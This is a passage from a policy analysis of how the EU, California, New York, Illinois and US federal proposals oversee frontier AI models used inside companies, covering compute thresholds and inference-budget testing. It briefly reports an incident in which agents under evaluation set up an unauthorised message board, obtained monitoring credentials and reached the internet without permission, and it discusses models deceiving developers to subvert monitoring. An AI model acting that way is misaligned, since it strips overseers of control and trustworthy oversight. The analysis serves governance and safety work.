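The AI Office also receives a general framework describing each signatory's safety processes and, when the company places a model on the market, a Model Report with detailed test results. Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see little beyond the framework for a model that stays inside the company. This seems inconsistent with their reading of Recital 97, under which such a model can count as placed on the market and so should need a Model Report too. An auditor who accepts that reading should ask for the report.

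Article 101 of the Act as adopted in 2024 lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This power applies from August 2026.

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, explicitly covers internal use. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious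 crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

"Deploy" has a narrower meaning in the statute than in ordinary speech. It means making a model available to a third party, and it excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, so it owes the public no such report on a model that only its staff use. It has other duties that do apply inside the company:

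- **A published framework.** The developer must publish, and comply with, a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. This must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the security of unreleased weights. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally".
- **Summaries of risk.** Every three months, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may choose another reasonable schedule as long as it informs the office in writing.
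- **Incident reports.** The developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the same office. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

A company decides what to put in its framework but must then follow it, which makes its promises enforceable. The state can also penalise materially false statements about compliance, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The weakness is that the company can change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. It could therefore relax its conditions for internal use and explain the decision a month later.

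The statute requires a developer to summarise "any assessment" it makes, but does not prescribe how many assessments it should make or what they should contain. The company's own framework sets those details, so an overseer has to start with the framework to determine whether a thin summary breaks the law.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that they cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties. An earlier version would have made risk assessments of internal models public. The final law only requires companies to give the state confidential summaries, which are exempt from public records requests.

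### New York and Illinois

New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2026 to follow California's law. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the replacement text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists the same sections in the state's code, effective 1 January 2027. The thresholds and the definition of catastrophic risk match California's. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the required frameworks and transparency reports as identical in the two states.

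Enforcement differs more. A new office within New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the three-monthly summaries, and developers need its agreement to use a different schedule. The office can share the summaries with other government bodies. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. This means they cannot delay the deadline just by postponing a conclusion. Courts can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

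Large developers must also register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew the registration at least every two years. The filing names the company, its addresses, its main owners and three people officials can contact. It does not list the company's models. A developer that fails to file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day.

The New York office may write rules to implement the law, and can consider requiring further reports if they would improve safety and transparency. It could use this power to ask for a list of internal models, but a developer might challenge such a rule in court. The law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

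Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats most of the California text and staggers the start dates. The requirements for registration, incident reports and summaries of internal risk begin on 1 January 2027. Illinois does not require developers to publish a framework until 1 January 2028, although those covered by the other two states' laws will already have one.

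The main addition is an annual audit, also starting in 2028. The developer must hire a third party that has expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the company, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. The audit assesses the company's internal controls and its compliance with the framework and summary requirements. Because the framework must address internal use, the audit must cover that too.

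Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also gets the redacted copy, but the act gives officials no clear right to the full report. An earlier version of the bill, the engrossed text from the Illinois General Assembly, sets the same penalties as New York's and also applies them to a company that fails to have an audit.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
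|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In effect** | August 2025 for general-purpose models | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| **Internal use** | Probably covered, by interpretation | Covered by name | Covered by name | Covered by name |
| **Routine reports** | General framework; Model Report if the model counts as on the market | Summary every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the agency agrees to |
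| **Incident deadline** | 2 to 15 days, by type | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
| **Who receives reports** | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
| **Maximum penalty** | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

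### What the states count as an incident

The short deadlines in New York and Illinois matter less than they seem to, because all three states define a critical safety incident narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, theft of the weights, or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also includes actual harm from a catastrophic risk, but a catastrophic risk is one involving mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

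None of these laws would therefore require a company to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied the weights of the world's strongest model, if nobody had yet been hurt. The California Assembly's analysis shows that legislators deliberately narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. The EU Code is better on this point because it treats a serious security breach as reportable in itself.

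One reporting category does not require harm. A developer must report when a model uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

It is unclear whether this wording covers the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage on the scale of a catastrophe, so the break-in would have to fall under the deception category. The agents' unauthorised message board and their access to OpenAI's monitoring credentials might count as deception. The evaluation was meant to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exception for deliberate tests might not apply. But a company in OpenAI's position could argue that agents trying to complete an evaluation had broken rules without deceiving anyone.

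A safety officer should not wait for certainty in a case like this, because all three states allow early reports to be amended and none makes the reports public.

### The White House accord

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The president has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for AI in general.

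The two-page accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
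4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The controls apply during training, so they cover a model before any customer can use it. The passage on hacking followed the testing incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. As written, the accord goes further than SB 53, which requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors but doesn't require an audit.

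The pledge is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. The reports it calls for go to each company's own board. Trump called the pledge morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

State law could give the pledge some force. If a signatory wrote the four layers into its published framework, California could penalise it for failing to follow them. A regulator or investor could reasonably ask each company whether it has done so and, if not, why.

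### Bills in Congress

The broadest federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, whose lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft they published in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have required large developers to publish frameworks covering internal use, much as the states do.

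The bill would strengthen enforcement. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models used internally, to a federal under secretary. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting ten days could cost ten times California's maximum.

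*The FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would also require the largest developers to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence, for continuing assessment. The bill defines an assessment as a review of whether the company's framework, practices and safeguards are adequate to achieve an acceptable level of risk mitigation. This is more demanding than the compliance audit in Illinois, which a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. It also leaves the verifier to judge what level of risk is acceptable, which AI evaluators do not agree on.

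The bill's most important power for internal deployment would let the Secretary of Commerce quickly suspend or limit the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *HR9925*. Provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, and final orders would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. None of the three state laws explicitly gives an agency this kind of power. It resembles the FDA's clinical hold, but the secretary would need evidence of imminent danger, not just gaps in a company's filing. That evidence would be hard to get for a model that only its developer can examine.

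Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wants to add language on containment in response to the Hugging Face incident. In August, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that he was also pressing for a September markup, where committee members would amend the bill and vote on it. A containment rule would fill a gap in the state laws, which require a company to describe how it manages the risk of a model evading control but set no minimum standard for the environment in which the model runs.

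Progress has been slow. As of early September, the FRONTIER Act had gone no further than its referral to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On 17 September, Saxena reported that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The main source of opposition to the bill is its effect on state law. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the bill as a single national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. According to PolicyRisk's summary, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but states would keep their general laws and their power to regulate how people use AI. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the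 June draft turned the floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. For internal use, the bill would bring daily fines, continuing verification and an emergency brake, but states would lose the freedom to go further. That trade looks favourable if Congress passes the bill with those powers intact, and much less so if negotiators remove them and keep the limits on the states.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of advanced systems would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Kwon and Casper point out a flaw in the bill's enforcement. The bill bars developers that have not complied from deploying a system, but defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so a company that never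 planned to release a model would lose nothing by ignoring the programme. The programme would test for scheming and loss of control, both of which can happen without a release.

### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

In January 2026, before Illinois passed its law, Kwon and Casper reported that AI rules were unclear about which internal uses they covered, that compliance checks took place at fixed points while internal models kept changing, and that regulators had no independent way to learn which models existed. Later legislation has narrowed some of these gaps.

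Kwon and Casper mainly criticize the state laws for not defining "extensive" internal use. California and New York still do not define it, and Illinois has copied the phrase. But this matters less than their paper suggests, because the word "extensively" appears in only one item of the framework, on reviewing safeguards as part of the decision to use a model. The duties to manage risk from internal use and to send summaries apply to any amount of internal use. A company can argue about when it should have held its review, but it cannot use the missing definition to avoid sending summaries.

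A company could define "extensive use" in its own framework, for example as beginning once a model can change production code or more than a hundred employees have access to it. The company would then have to keep to that definition. In the EU, by contrast, it is unclear whether the Act's duties on models apply at all, and the Code cannot resolve that.

A one-off assessment can become outdated as a model changes. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then retrains every day through February. By March its abilities may have changed a great deal, even though no single change was large enough to require disclosure. They argue that in both the EU and the US states, the company decides which changes matter.

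The state laws are even weaker here than this criticism implies. Each requires a company to explain how it decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures, but those disclosures are the public reports that accompany deployment. If a model used only inside the company changes in ability, the company does not have to report the change to the state, and the regulator has to wait for the next summary.

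Because the summaries are three months apart, a model with an internal phase as short as Mythos Preview's could go from first use to public announcement between two of them. Illinois's audit will be more thorough but will happen only once a year. The FRONTIER Act's continuing verification would come closest to solving this problem. Among the rules already in force, the EU Code's triggers address it best, although the company still judges whether a change has materially undermined its earlier case for safety.

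An agency cannot request documents about a model it doesn't know exists. Kwon and Casper credited New York's registration scheme with identifying the companies, though not their models, and criticised California for having nothing similar. Illinois will have an annual register from January 2027. There are only a few frontier developers and most are well known, so a list of their names adds little. A list of their internal models would be much more useful, but no state requires one.

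The paper also found that no state had a way to verify what companies told it. Illinois's audit, in 2028, will be the first such check. Until then, regulators depend on penalties for false statements and on employees willing to report a problem.

California protects whistleblowers from retaliation, but only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a problem while working on something else may not be covered, and legislators removed contractors from the definition, according to the Assembly's analysis. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law doesn't require a company to tell the state about a specific and substantial danger it has found, so an employee may be the only person both able and willing to report it. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions. The Illinois bill's provisions largely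 follow California's and require a company to update anonymous complainants every month.

### SB 53 after its first year

California's law is the only one of the three with a track record, and little of it is public. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviewed the approach in November, about a year after the law passed. It describes the approach's purpose as producing evidence. Governments risk locking in bad rules if they regulate too early and leaving people exposed if they wait. California lets companies design their own safeguards and disclose the results, while public bodies check their claims.

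The report calls this a critical first step and notes that New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks. It adds that several risks that had been hypothetical were documented over the same year, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and broke into outside databases. California still has to settle basic questions, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Ziosi and colleagues also want the state to build its capacity for evaluation, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

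These recommendations suggest that the state has so far done more to collect companies' claims than to check them. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but for the summaries of internal risk it only requires the office to set up a confidential channel and restrict access. Automated AI research happens mostly inside companies, so these summaries are the state's main routine source of information about it.

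The first official figures will come in a yearly report that the office must produce starting 1 January 2027, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. The report must contain anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents, but it does not have to cover the summaries, so the public will still not know how many the companies have sent or whether anyone found them adequate.

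## Choosing what brings a model under oversight

The EU, California and New York decide which models to regulate mainly by how much compute was used to train them. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic" (large-scale) risk if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. But a company can also make a model more capable by using more compute to run it, which these thresholds mostly don't count. Oversight of internal models therefore needs other triggers, and a rule for deciding when a changed model needs a new review.

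### Why lawmakers chose training compute

Language models have tended to improve predictably as developers used more computation and data to train them. Training compute can therefore stand in for ability, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes it as a way to identify which models need closer attention. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) adds that training compute is practical to use because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number that companies can easily estimate.

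Companies can also estimate training compute before there is a model to test for dangerous abilities. They reserve chips long before a large training run, so the European Commission expects them to work out the total before they start. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

An auditor can check the figure without seeing the model's weights. The Commission's formula multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% of that peak, would take about 69 days to perform 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

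California combines this trigger with the revenue test described earlier, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains as a way to spare smaller companies and less capable systems.

A fixed threshold becomes outdated as training runs grow. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, which dates from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. In February, the Commission had made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year but had postponed work on other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Raising the threshold would reduce the number of regulated models but not address abilities that come from inference.

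### Ord's two cases

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford University researcher Toby Ord (2025) argues that the effect of inference scaling on regulation depends on whether developers spend the extra inference compute on users' tasks or on training better models.

**Inference when a model is deployed.** Ord cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in inference on a task can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below every legal threshold, uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, which is above them all. A company could afford this for a few important tasks, but not for every customer.

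Ord also expected some benefits. If a model needs 100 times as much inference, its developer can at first run it on only 1% as many tasks, so its effect on the world is more gradual. Stolen weights are also worth less, because the thief still has to pay for the inference. That helps little if the thief wants answers to only a few questions, such as how to obtain a weapon.

He wanted to keep compute thresholds, because the most capable models would probably still need a lot of training and the gains from inference often level off. His suggestions included setting a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to reason at length, and testing abilities directly with large inference budgets.

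A company can also spend heavily on inference to get unusually good answers from a model, then train the next model on them. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Repeating the process is called iterated distillation and amplification.

Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero worked this way. An untrained network played 25,000 games against itself using a search through possible moves, which made it play much better than it could alone. The developers then trained the network to predict the moves chosen with the search, so that it could play nearly as well without searching. They repeated this cycle for 40 days. The final network reached a rating of 5,185 with the search, far above any human, and 3,055 without it, which is professional level.

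Ord thought the same method might greatly speed up progress in language models, but he warned that it might stall and that no company was known to have made it work. If it did work, a company could make its best model much more capable without outsiders knowing. The computation would count toward the EU threshold, but Ord pointed out that the duties begin only when a model reaches the EU market.

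The Commission's guidelines narrow that gap by treating a model as placed on the market if its internal use is essential to a company's products or services. Whether work on the next model qualifies is open to dispute, as it is under Recital 97.

### What later evidence has done to the argument

In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tested both cases against public benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. MIRI has an interest in whether training-compute thresholds work, because it has proposed an international agreement built on them. Ruiloba Portilla compared how many tokens different models needed to score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300.

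Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures are close to Ord's example, in which four orders of magnitude of inference replace three of training.

Longer reasoning can make up for less training only up to a limit, which is evidence against Ord's example. Scores levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens in every period studied, and models with more training scored higher at any given token budget. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore unlikely to match one trained with 10²⁷ just by reasoning for longer. However, newer models can generally use more tokens before their scores stop improving.

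The study covers single benchmark runs, mostly on scientific and technical questions, and relies on estimates of training compute for most closed models. It does not cover repeated attempts with a way to pick out the successes, or teams of agents working for weeks. A developer with its own chips is best placed to use these methods. The study therefore weakens Ord's first case as it applies to ordinary use by customers, but does not settle whether it holds for intensive use inside a company.

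The evidence on Ord's second case is indirect. Developers are building smaller models relative to their training compute, which makes them cheaper to run. The cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of 73 per year, although estimates vary widely. Producing training data with a model has therefore become much cheaper, but public data cannot show whether companies are repeating Ord's cycle. Falling costs also undermine the benefits he expected, because at the median rate a hundredfold increase in cost would be reversed in about 13 months.

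Training compute does not measure the abilities a model gains from inference. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds that it also misses abilities gained from tools and from restricted assets such as classified data. For example, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown software flaw. The paper also cites research in which specialised data improved performance by the same amount as a thousandfold increase in pre-training. A frontier developer's private code and research records could be such assets, and outside testers rarely have them.

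The main objection to this view is that tools and inference still depend on a strong underlying model. Big Sleep, for example, used one at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept this and recommend supplementing controls on models rather than replacing them.

### Piochi's inference gap

Luiz Felipe Caparelli Piochi, of the French research institute Inria, makes a more specific proposal. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, presented in 2026, describes three problems for rules based on training:

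- **Thresholds no longer match ability.** The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold, but matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.
- **Test results become outdated.** An evaluation at one inference budget says little about the same model at a much larger one.
- **Auditors cannot follow the reasoning.** Companies often hide a model's intermediate steps, and the steps they do show may not reflect what actually produced the answer.

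All three problems get worse with agents, because one task can involve hundreds of calls to the model. The paper proposes a reform for each. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a user can set for a single call, and auditors would check this against signed technical specifications and logs. Developers would test for dangerous abilities at that maximum budget. For high-risk uses, they would keep full records of the model's reasoning and show them to auditors on request.

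These reforms need no scientific breakthrough, and the EU could add them to its Code of Practice. But a limit on each call is a weak control for internal agents, which can make any number of calls. A company should instead declare the total budget for a task, including every agent that works on it. The reforms also assume that the provider controls the computers running the model, which fits internal use but not models that anyone can download. Records of reasoning will help only as far as they are accurate, and Caparelli Piochi acknowledges that their accuracy remains an open research problem.

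### What the thresholds count

The hypothetical model described earlier, with 2 × 10¹¹ active parameters (the ones it uses for each token), took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 2 × 10¹³ tokens. Suppose its developer then runs a million internal tasks of 10⁸ tokens each:

10⁶ × 10⁸ × 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) = 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about 1.7 times the training compute. By the earlier rules of thumb, once a model of any size has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, running it has used more compute than training it. In this example, that happens after 600,000 tasks.

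The thresholds treat this spending differently depending on its purpose. The table compares the Commission's guidelines with the text of SB 53 as reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. New York's definition is nearly identical to SB 53's.

| Use of computation | EU, 10²⁵ FLOP | California and New York, 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | Counts | Counts |
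| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Ordinary internal tasks, such as writing code | Does not count | Does not count |
| Producing synthetic training data | Counts, including discarded data, unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model that teaches a smaller one | Does not count | Not mentioned |

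The hypothetical model exceeds the EU threshold from its original training alone, but is well below the American one. Suppose the company then runs two million tasks to produce training data, using 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It keeps the best 5% of the output, or 10¹³ tokens, and trains the model on that using another 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The total under the EU's method is 1.16 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If California also counts data production, its total is the same and the model exceeds the American threshold. Otherwise, the total is only 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company also has some choice over whether to call the work data production or reinforcement learning, in which a model likewise generates many attempts and learns from the best. SB 53 explicitly counts the computation used for reinforcement learning.

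Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, creates another gap. If a model with 2 × 10¹⁰ parameters learned from 10¹³ tokens written by the hypothetical model, generating those tokens would take 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training on them would take 1.2 × 10²⁴. The European Commission excludes the larger model's training, so the total is about half the EU threshold. The Commission's broad definition of a model's lifecycle might still cover a smaller model made by the same company. New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models, but legislators removed that provision in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

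The EU guidelines exclude computation that improves a model only through lessons learned by humans, such as experiments that lead to a better training method. This exclusion may not apply if AI agents run the experiments and apply the lessons themselves, but the guidelines leave the question open. The Commission should settle it, because research by agents could become one of the largest uses of computation inside these companies.

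### Comparing the possible triggers

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | How a company could avoid it | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | Large new models, before training ends | Smaller models with large budgets, new tools or private data | Shift spending to inference; label data production as research | An auditor with chip logs |
| **Measured capability** | Dangerous ability, whatever its source | Abilities that nobody tests for or that need a larger budget | Test late, or with poor tools and small budgets | An independent evaluator with access to the model |
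| **Spending on inference or internal research** | Large agent runs and automated AI research | Dangerous tasks that need little computation | Divide the work among projects or affiliates | An auditor with job logs and accounts |
| **Access given to the model** | Opportunities for sabotage and escape | Misuse by staff, theft, and access the model gains without permission | Run agents through employees' accounts | A security auditor with permission records |
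| **The developer as a whole** | Every model in the company, including secret ones | New or small developers | Stay below the size limit | Officials with company accounts |

Measured capability is the trigger most closely tied to the danger, but it cannot be the only one, because someone has to decide which models to test before there are any results. The developer also controls how hard the testers try, and has a reason to avoid finding a result that would bring extra duties.

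Spending is easier to measure, but any fixed limit would need frequent revision. As costs fell, a limit set in dollars would allow far more capability without oversight each year. The total is also a poor guide to risk, since a company could use 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a million routine code reviews or for one long search for flaws in banking software. A limit on each task would identify the search, and the share of computation used for AI research would show how far the company had automated that research.

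Goemans and colleagues consider asking cloud companies to watch for unusual patterns of inference, but doubt that dangerous uses would stand out. This method is even less promising when a developer uses its own data centres, because no cloud company can monitor the inference there.

A model's access is the most useful trigger for oversight of internal deployment. A company's security systems already record which accounts can change production code, start training runs or reach the internet, and an auditor can check those records without judging how intelligent the model is. The trigger would have to cover the access a model has in practice as well as the access it is allowed, since OpenAI's agents gained internet access that nobody had given them. Helpful-only models also need a separate rule, because they could give an employee dangerous advice without any tools.

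Outsiders may not know that a model exists, and supervising the developer as a whole would solve this problem. Ord thinks the loss of transparency strengthens the case for this approach. Goemans and colleagues see such supervision as a foundation for other controls, but warn that it can turn into form-filling and favour established companies.

California's size test uses the previous year's revenue, so it would miss a well-funded laboratory that used its models only internally and sold nothing. Such a laboratory would still have to report critical safety incidents, but it would not count as a "large frontier developer", so it would not have to publish a framework or send summaries of internal risk to the state. A test based on annual spending on computation would catch it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by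 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify them.

The best arrangement would use several triggers for different purposes. A regulator should decide whether to supervise a developer based on the developer's total spending on computation, and should use planned training compute as early notice of a new model. Giving the model access to important systems, or removing its safeguards, should trigger a review before internal use begins. The model's measured capability should determine how strict its safeguards must be.

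### When a change should restart the review

The EU guidelines treat everything a company does to a model after its large pre-training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. This prevents a company from avoiding its duties by renaming a model, but it does not establish when an old review stops being valid. The guidelines do set a threshold for other companies, which normally take on a provider's duties if they modify the model using more than a third of its original training compute.

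That test would work badly for internal changes. A third of the hypothetical model's training compute is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/20,000 of the original training compute, and could be enough to remove its refusals. Giving the model permission to edit the software that monitors it would require no training.

An early version of California's vetoed SB 1047 covered more of the right changes. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it defined a "post-training modification" as any change to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards and integration with other software. But it set no minimum size for a change, so if every such modification required a new review, connecting a model to an office calendar might require one.

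A better test is whether the change could make the evidence from the last review wrong. The following changes should restart at least part of it:

- **Training** that weakens the model's refusals, or raises its score on a fixed set of dangerous-ability tests by more than a margin agreed in advance.
- **Tools or data** that add a new kind of ability, such as a debugger for finding software flaws or confidential records of unpatched ones.
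- **Permissions** to change production code, start training runs, reach the internet, read passwords or alter monitoring. These should always require a review, even if the model itself is the same.
- **Budgets** above the largest one the evaluators tested. At Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate, a 50% increase in inference is worth about a third more training, and a tenfold increase is worth about five times as much. Evaluators should therefore test well above the planned budget, so that small increases need no new review.
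- **Numbers of agents** beyond those tested, especially if the agents can communicate. Goemans and colleagues note that tests of a single model cannot reveal collusion or failures of coordination.
- **Outside discoveries**, such as a new way to get more from existing models. The evidence can become outdated even if the company has changed nothing.

The company should compare each new version with the last one evaluators reviewed, not with the previous day's, so that Kwon and Casper's continually retrained model would not escape review. It should also consider different kinds of changes together, because a modest budget increase and a new tool may matter much more in combination than separately.

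A new review does not have to repeat every test. If a model is given permission to start training runs, the company should test containment and monitoring again, but probably not the model's knowledge of pathogens. The company should keep a log of all changes, including those it judged too minor to review, so that an auditor can check a sample of its decisions. Reducing a model's permissions or budget should never require a review, because staff who see a problem must be able to do that at once.

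## Testing a model at large inference budgets

A model may score much higher on a test when given a larger inference budget. In an early public example from December 2024, OpenAI ran its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by François Chollet, who created the puzzles, reports that the model scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Anyone who knew only the first result would have underestimated what OpenAI could already do.

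### What repeated attempts do to a result

Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of finding a serious flaw in a program each time it tries, and each try costs $100. The formula given earlier for at least one success in *k* independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, produces these results:

| Attempts | Cost | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 0.2% |
| 10 | $1,000 | 2% |
| 100 | $10,000 | 18% |
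| 1,000 | $100,000 | 86% |
| 1,500 | $150,000 | 95% |

An evaluator who spends $1,000 would nearly always conclude that the model cannot do the task, while a company or an intelligence service that spends $100,000 would usually find the flaw.

By the same arithmetic, if all *k* attempts fail, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the success rate per attempt, *p*, is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), which is roughly 3/*k* when *k* is large. That limit is 26% after ten failures and 0.3% after a thousand, which still would not rule out the success rate of the model in the table.

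The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but a model's repeated attempts share the same weaknesses. Suppose a model has a 1% chance on one task in five and no chance on the others. The average is still 0.2%, and ten attempts at each task would solve 1.9% of the set, almost the same as in the table. A thousand attempts would solve 20%, not the 86% the formula predicts. The two cases look alike in a small test, so evaluators can't safely extrapolate from ten attempts to a thousand. The formula can also underestimate success, since agents that pass on notes from earlier attempts may do better than independent ones.

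An imperfect checker also limits what repetition can achieve. If it accepts every correct answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, a thousand attempts at *p* = 0.2% would produce about two correct answers and ten wrong ones that it accepts, so only about one accepted answer in six would be right. An attacker breaking into a network has a nearly perfect checker, because the attack either works or does not, but someone using a model's advice on laboratory work may need weeks to learn whether it was right.

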